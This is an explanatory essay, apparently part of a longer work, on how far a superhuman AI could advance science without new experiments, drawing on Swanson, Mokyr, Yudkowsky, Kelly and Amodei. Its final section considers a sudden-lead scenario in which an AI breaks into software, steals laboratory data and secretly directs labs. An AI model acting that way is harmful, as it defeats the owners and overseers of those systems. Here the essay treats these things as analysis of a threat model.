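People with Raynaud's syndrome get white, numb fingers in the cold because small blood vessels in their hands close up. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers. One set reported that these patients tend to have thick blood and sticky platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot). The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two sets rarely cited each other, and nobody seems to have proposed fish oil as a treatment. Swanson, who was not a doctor, proposed it without doing an experiment.

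Three years later doctors published a trial of 32 patients who took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil helped patients with the ordinary form of Raynaud's tolerate cold for longer, but did not help those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Swanson had found a good hypothesis by reading alone, but doctors needed a trial to learn which patients it was true for.

A machine could make such comparisons on a far larger scale. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, and a person who spent a minute on each pair would need almost a million years. Mokyr says on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't* that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and that people can only recombine what they know about. For a machine that has read everything, what Mokyr calls access costs would be close to zero. *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith, 2026) claims that AI can do things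 human researchers cannot do even in groups, and comparing every paper with every other is a plausible example.

Some of the discoveries in earlier sections might have come sooner this way. By 1877 a very well-read mind could have compared the juices that the Navy's Arctic expeditions took, though it would first have had to doubt that everything called "lime juice" was the same. Anyone who learns only from records can be misled by their mistakes, and cannot learn from failed experiments that nobody published.

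Current AI systems also make many mistakes when they analyse existing data. David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist in Zurich, has AI agents write papers about government policies from public data. He and a colleague ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of these papers and found at least one severe error in each of 842 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by leading journals found a grave error in one in ten, though the two figures are not directly comparable. A superhuman mind would presumably make fewer mistakes, but economists would still have no quick way to confirm its conclusions.

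### Consequences that nobody has calculated

Mathematicians can confirm a result quickly, and they need no measurements to reach it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if a set of polynomial formulas for turning one list of numbers into another passes a certain test, another set of polynomials can always reverse it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 somebody using the AI model Fable announced a counterexample with three variables, which anyone can verify with a brief calculation. The counterexample already followed from the rules of algebra when the conjecture was made.

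In principle much of chemistry is like this too. Since the 1920s physicists have had an equation, Schrödinger's, that determines how almost any molecule behaves. The trouble is how many ways there are to arrange a molecule's electrons. If it has $n$ electrons of each spin, and chemists allow them $M$ possible orbitals, the number of arrangements is

$$\binom{M}{n}^2.$$

Water, with a modest choice of 24 orbitals and 5 electrons of each spin, has about 1.8 billion possible arrangements, which a computer can handle. Benzene, with 114 orbitals and 21 electrons of each spin, has about $10^{45}$. A computer that processed a billion billion arrangements a second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to go through them once.

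Chemists therefore use approximations, which are excellent for benzene but less reliable for reactions on metal surfaces, such as the one in an ammonia plant. At room temperature, an error of just 10 kilojoules per mole in the energy needed to start a reaction, about 3 percent of the energy of a typical carbon bond, changes the predicted speed by a factor of 57. A superhuman mind might well invent better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

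Biology is harder to simulate. A conventional simulation of a moving protein advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. In 2010 a supercomputer built for the purpose took months to simulate one millisecond of a small protein's motion. A human cell takes about a day to divide, or nearly a hundred million milliseconds, and it contains billions of proteins.

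AlphaFold bypassed the physics of folding, but it had to learn from measured protein shapes. Biologists are now trying something similar with whole cells. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) describes AI models that learn from the gene activity of millions of human and mouse cells and predict what happens when a gene stops working. Early experiments suggest that the predictions are surprisingly accurate, but the available data are patchy and inconsistent. A smarter mind could learn more from such data, though it might still need measurements to find out where its predictions fail.

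Even a perfect calculation needs accurate starting values. Weather forecasts go wrong because small errors in the first measurements grow. If the errors double every two days, forecasting twenty days further ahead requires measurements $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as accurate.

### Facts that nobody has measured

Holst and Frølich could not have deduced from chemistry alone that guinea pigs cannot make vitamin C and rats can. That difference is an accident of evolution, and biology has many such accidents. Even a scientist who knew every law of physics would have to learn about them by observing the animals or reading the records of someone who had.

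Mokyr emphasizes in his Nobel lecture slides that new instruments have often set off waves of scientific advance. One of his examples is X-ray crystallography, the use of X-rays to determine how atoms are arranged in a crystal. It contributed to the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 and has led to more than twenty Nobel prizes. It also produced most of the protein structures on which AlphaFold was later trained. A superhuman mind that read every biology book in existence in 1900 would not have found those structures.

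Gravitational waves show how far thought can go. Einstein predicted these ripples in space and time from his own theory in 1916. In the printed version of his lecture, which Conversable Economist quotes, Mokyr notes that physicists confirmed them only in 2015, with an instrument that depends on lasers. The detector's first signal also revealed two black holes, each about thirty times as heavy as the sun, that had spiralled into each other. Einstein's equations allow such a pair to exist, but they do not determine whether any exist or where.

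### What a webcam could show

The best-known argument that a superhuman mind would need very little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who warns about the dangers of such minds. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over about six weeks they send 4,194,304 binary digits. The digits form one frame of a film from another universe, and the next frame arrives ten years later. The best minds on Earth study each frame, and people work out much of the senders' physics from the first three.

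Yudkowsky concludes that people, even Einstein, make very poor use of what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might not yet prefer it to Newton's theory.

The webcam could not show which theory was right. For an apple near the ground, relativity corrects Newton's theory by about one part in a billion, or roughly a nanometre in a fall of one metre. If the webcam spreads a thousand pixels over that metre, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is a million times too coarse to detect the difference. Einstein had better data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and he used this to check his equations.

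Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but he replies that people assume this limit must be close to what they can do themselves, when it may be vastly higher. The limit he describes is that of an ideal reasoner, which would need infinite computing power to consider every hypothesis a computer could express. Any real mind would also be limited by how much it could calculate, as chemists are with benzene.

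Another objection, raised in 2008 by a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that a few observations rule out some possibilities but can leave a very wide range of others. The commenter doubted that a mind could deduce even chemistry from so few, unless only one consistent set of physical laws is possible. The objection seems right for chemistry and even stronger for biology, because many different animals could have evolved under the same laws.

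The story also relies on other people's experiments more than its moral suggests. The humans eventually talk the aliens into giving them Internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, and secretly send orders to their laboratories. This takes three alien days from the first conversation, or half a billion human years. Yudkowsky's humans have an enormous amount of time to think, but they still learn from records and need somebody to mix the chemicals.

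### Twenty experiments for a million hypotheses

The limit that Yudkowsky mentions makes it possible to calculate how few experiments a perfect reasoner would need. Suppose there are a million equally likely hypotheses and one of them is true. An experiment with a yes-or-no answer does the most good if half the hypotheses predict yes and half predict no, because either answer then removes half of them. A million becomes 500,000, then 250,000, and after ten experiments about 977 are left. In general the number of experiments needed is at least

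$$\log_2 N,$$

where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. For a million this is 19.9, so it takes 20 experiments at best.

This is a very small number, but it holds only if the experiments are that good. For unreliable experiments, the table gives theoretical minimums.

| What each experiment can do | Experiments needed |
|---|---|
| Divide the hypotheses in half, never wrong | 20 |
| Divide them in half, wrong 10% of the time | About 38 |
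| Divide them in half, wrong 40% of the time | About 690 |
| Test one hypothesis at a time, never wrong | About 500,000 on average |

BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst was much closer to the last row than to the first, because testing one mixture revealed little about most of the others. Mittasch's rough ideas about oxides helped, and a chemist with a good theory of metal surfaces could have learned far more from each test. A superhuman mind would start with whatever theory existed and choose its experiments well. But it cannot rule out half of a million hypotheses unless they predict different results for an experiment that somebody can carry out.

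The true hypothesis also has to be on the list, or even twenty perfect experiments would leave one false hypothesis or none. Bosch's steel tubes burst because hydrogen weakened the hot steel in a way that experienced engineers had not thought of. According to *Nobel laureates in Dubai* (Kumar, 2026), the Nobel-winning physicist Duncan Haldane thinks the best discoveries are often accidents of this kind and doubts that AI can make them.

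But a better mind has a large advantage here. Doubling the list requires only one more experiment, and a list of a trillion hypotheses requires just 40. Somebody who could think of a million times as many explanations as Bosch's engineers would be much less likely to leave out the right one, and would need only twenty more experiments. This is the best reason to believe that Yudkowsky is at least partly right.

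### Waiting for results

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the opposite view "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Kelly quotes a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how artificial proteins fold within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and has working nanotechnology two days later. He predicts that "not much" would happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

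Kelly argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading everything biologists have written, because the data are missing. He adds that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that simulations do not remove this delay because scientists have to test them against real cells, which live at their own speed. He returned to the subject in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

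Protein folding has turned out better for Kelly's opponents than his tone suggests. AlphaFold needed no new measurements. The existing ones had taken decades, though, as Kelly would expect, and a predicted shape is still far from a working nanomachine. His essay is most convincing about things nobody has measured yet. It is weaker on how much scientists could still learn from existing data, which he doesn't estimate.

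Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AI has so far learned quickly from what people have written down, but much useful knowledge is unwritten, and going beyond what people know requires experiments. They think the social cost of experiments sets a hard limit on the speed of progress in areas from drug testing to economic policy. They also argue that some outcomes, such as elections, depend so much on chance that the best human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as possible. If they are right, a superhuman mind could improve little on those forecasters.

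Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things, such as data and the speed of the physical world, also limit progress. Like Kelly, he uses the example of particle physics, where a superintelligence might do little better than today's physicists without a bigger accelerator. But he expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. This is mainly because a small number of discoveries account for much of the progress, and scientists could have made many of them earlier. For instance, biologists first saw CRISPR's DNA repeats in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn the system into a gene-editing tool.

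cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, objects from Mokyr's point of view that Amodei does not consider how people organize and share scientific knowledge. This matters even for a mind that never forgets anything. If each company keeps its experiments secret, each company's AI has to repeat work that another has already done.

### How much faster could a project go?

Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold increase in speed. Whether that is possible depends largely on how much of a project consists of waiting. Suppose researchers spend a share $w$ of their time waiting for experiments, and that better choices reduce the waiting to a fraction $r$ of what it was. If everything else became instant, the project would go

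$$\frac{1}{w\,r}$$

times as fast. Take a ten-year project in which waiting takes 40 percent of the time. Instant thought removes six years and leaves four, so the project is at most 2.5 times as fast. If the mind also chooses its experiments so well that it halves the waiting, two years remain and the project is 5 times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Instant thought | Instant thought and half the waiting | Waiting that can remain at tenfold speed |
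|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times as fast | 40 times | All of it |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 5 times | A quarter |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | An eighth |

These figures are upper limits, because some of the time not spent waiting goes into building equipment and preparing samples, which takes time however fast one thinks. The economist Luis Garicano makes the same point about medicine in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Inventing any number of cancer compounds would not speed up progress much if each still needed years of clinical trials. Regulation causes part of that delay, but part is the time needed to find out whether patients live longer.

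Running experiments in parallel can greatly shorten the wait. Twenty month-long experiments take twenty months if each depends on the result of the one before. But a mind that can plan them all in advance can run them at the same time and finish in one month. It can number the million hypotheses in binary, which takes twenty digits, and have each experiment test one digit.

Few real experiments can divide the hypotheses so neatly, but a large laboratory can make up for this by running many experiments at once. If it can test 1,000 groups of 1,000 hypotheses in parallel, one round finds the right group and a second finds the right hypothesis. This takes two months instead of twenty, but requires about 2,000 experiments instead of twenty.

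Running experiments in parallel does not help when a later experiment depends on an earlier result that nobody could predict. If $k$ rounds must run in sequence and each takes time $t$, the project takes at least $kt$, however many robots the laboratory has. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because he thinks experiments have an unavoidable delay and scientists must repeat them a certain number of times.

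Better instruments can reduce $t$. A sailor who gets almost no vitamin C takes roughly one to three months to show signs of scurvy, and a guinea pig takes two or three weeks. Once chemists knew what vitamin C was, they could measure it in a glass of juice within minutes. A superhuman mind would probably work hard to find quick tests like this. But chemists could rely on the test only because slower animal experiments had already shown that they were measuring the right substance. For a process such as human ageing, nobody yet has a quick test that doctors can fully trust.

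Robots help mainly by running many experiments at once and working at night. Ginkgo's laboratory tested far more mixtures than people could have by hand, but its six rounds took about a month each on average, and GPT-5's thinking is very unlikely to have taken up most of that time. A much smarter model might have needed fewer rounds, but faster thinking would not have made each round much shorter.

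The gains will also vary between fields. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a better way to search through combinations, and they contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few unexplained observations. They also distinguish between stages of research. AlphaFold strongly aids design, for example, while tools that suggest new questions help in subtler ways. This fits the formula, since speeding up one stage means the others take up a larger share of the remaining time.

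### What Mokyr says about AI

Mokyr is optimistic about AI but does not expect it to replace scientists' other tools. In his Nobel slides, he calls it "a fabulous RA" (research assistant) and includes a passage, written by ChatGPT in under 20 seconds, praising AI as the best research assistant ever devised. In Marketplace's *Nobel winner Mokyr on innovation, AI and humans messing things up* (2025), he rejects the idea that AI will replace the human race and describes it as another tool for research. When Aventine asked how AI would change the world, he said it would be "rash and irresponsible" to answer and compared the question to asking Newcomen about the future of his steam engine.

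By July 2026 Mokyr was more definite about AI's effect on science. At a conference in Zagreb, he said that nobody knows what AI will mean for society, but that it is certain to speed up research and will help produce medicines, materials and forms of energy that people cannot yet imagine, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Nobelovci*. He compared AI to a microscope because both can do something better than people can.

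The comparison with a microscope is partly misleading, because a microscope produces new observations, such as Lister's clear view of bacteria, whereas a language model without a laboratory works on observations that somebody has already made. In Mokyr's scheme, the model lowers access costs and works out consequences, but it widens the base of knowledge behind a technique by measurement only when people or robots carry out its experiments.

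Mokyr has also said that a shortage of skilled people, rather than of money, holds back new technologies. Российская газета's *Нобелевский лауреат Мокир* (2026) reports that he gave railways as an example, because there was enough capital to build them but too few engineers. He was discussing treatments for ageing, which he thinks may eventually matter more than AI. But if expertise is the main shortage, a machine that supplies it should speed up the development of those treatments, at least until the researchers are mostly waiting for results.

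None of these statements directly answers whether a superhuman mind would need experiments, but Mokyr's theory suggests an answer. He compares the epistemic base to a field of fixed size, and in that comparison instant thought is like an unlimited supply of workers. It would quickly bring every technique close to the best that existing knowledge allows, but further progress would then depend on expanding that base. Yudkowsky and Kelly disagree mainly about the size of that first gain, which nobody can measure in advance.

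### Could one project suddenly get far ahead?

Some people worry that whoever first builds a superhuman AI could gain such a lead within days or weeks that nobody else could resist or catch up. For this to happen through better technology, the AI would have to acquire the necessary knowledge in that time, which is much more likely in some fields than in others.

Software is the field where a superhuman mind is most likely to have the understanding at once. A program's behaviour follows from its code, and an AI that has the code can test an idea in seconds on a copy. Any security flaw it is looking for is already in the code, much as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was already there to be found. An AI could therefore go from knowing nothing about a program to breaking into it without slow experiments. It would know less about systems whose code it could not see, and an attack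 that works on a copy may fail on a real network with a different setup.

A lead in software could also give an AI access to other people's measurements, as it did for the humans in *That Alien Message*. Stolen laboratory data would save the AI years of experiments, but would include only what somebody had already measured.

AI research is partly software work and partly slow experiment, because some ideas can be judged only in large training runs. If the largest runs take three months each, a company can learn from at most four of them in succession each year, however fast its AI thinks. An AI would escape this limit if it could predict from small runs how a new design would perform in a large one.

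A sudden lead seems less likely in medicine, materials and most machinery. No one knows that a new material will last until it has survived months of heat or strain, or that a vaccine works until it has protected people exposed to the disease. Secret work in these fields also needs laboratories, supplies and often test subjects, which rivals might notice.

A lead that grows slowly can still become large. A laboratory that works 2.5 times as fast as its rivals does 25 years of their work in ten years, which puts it 15 years ahead. Its rivals would have time to copy its methods or build a similar AI, but only if they realized early enough what was happening. The first gains could come quickly even in slow fields, because an AI might find useful combinations of published facts, as Swanson did, on its first day. Most of these would still need testing, but for a few, a simple test that takes an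 afternoon might be enough.
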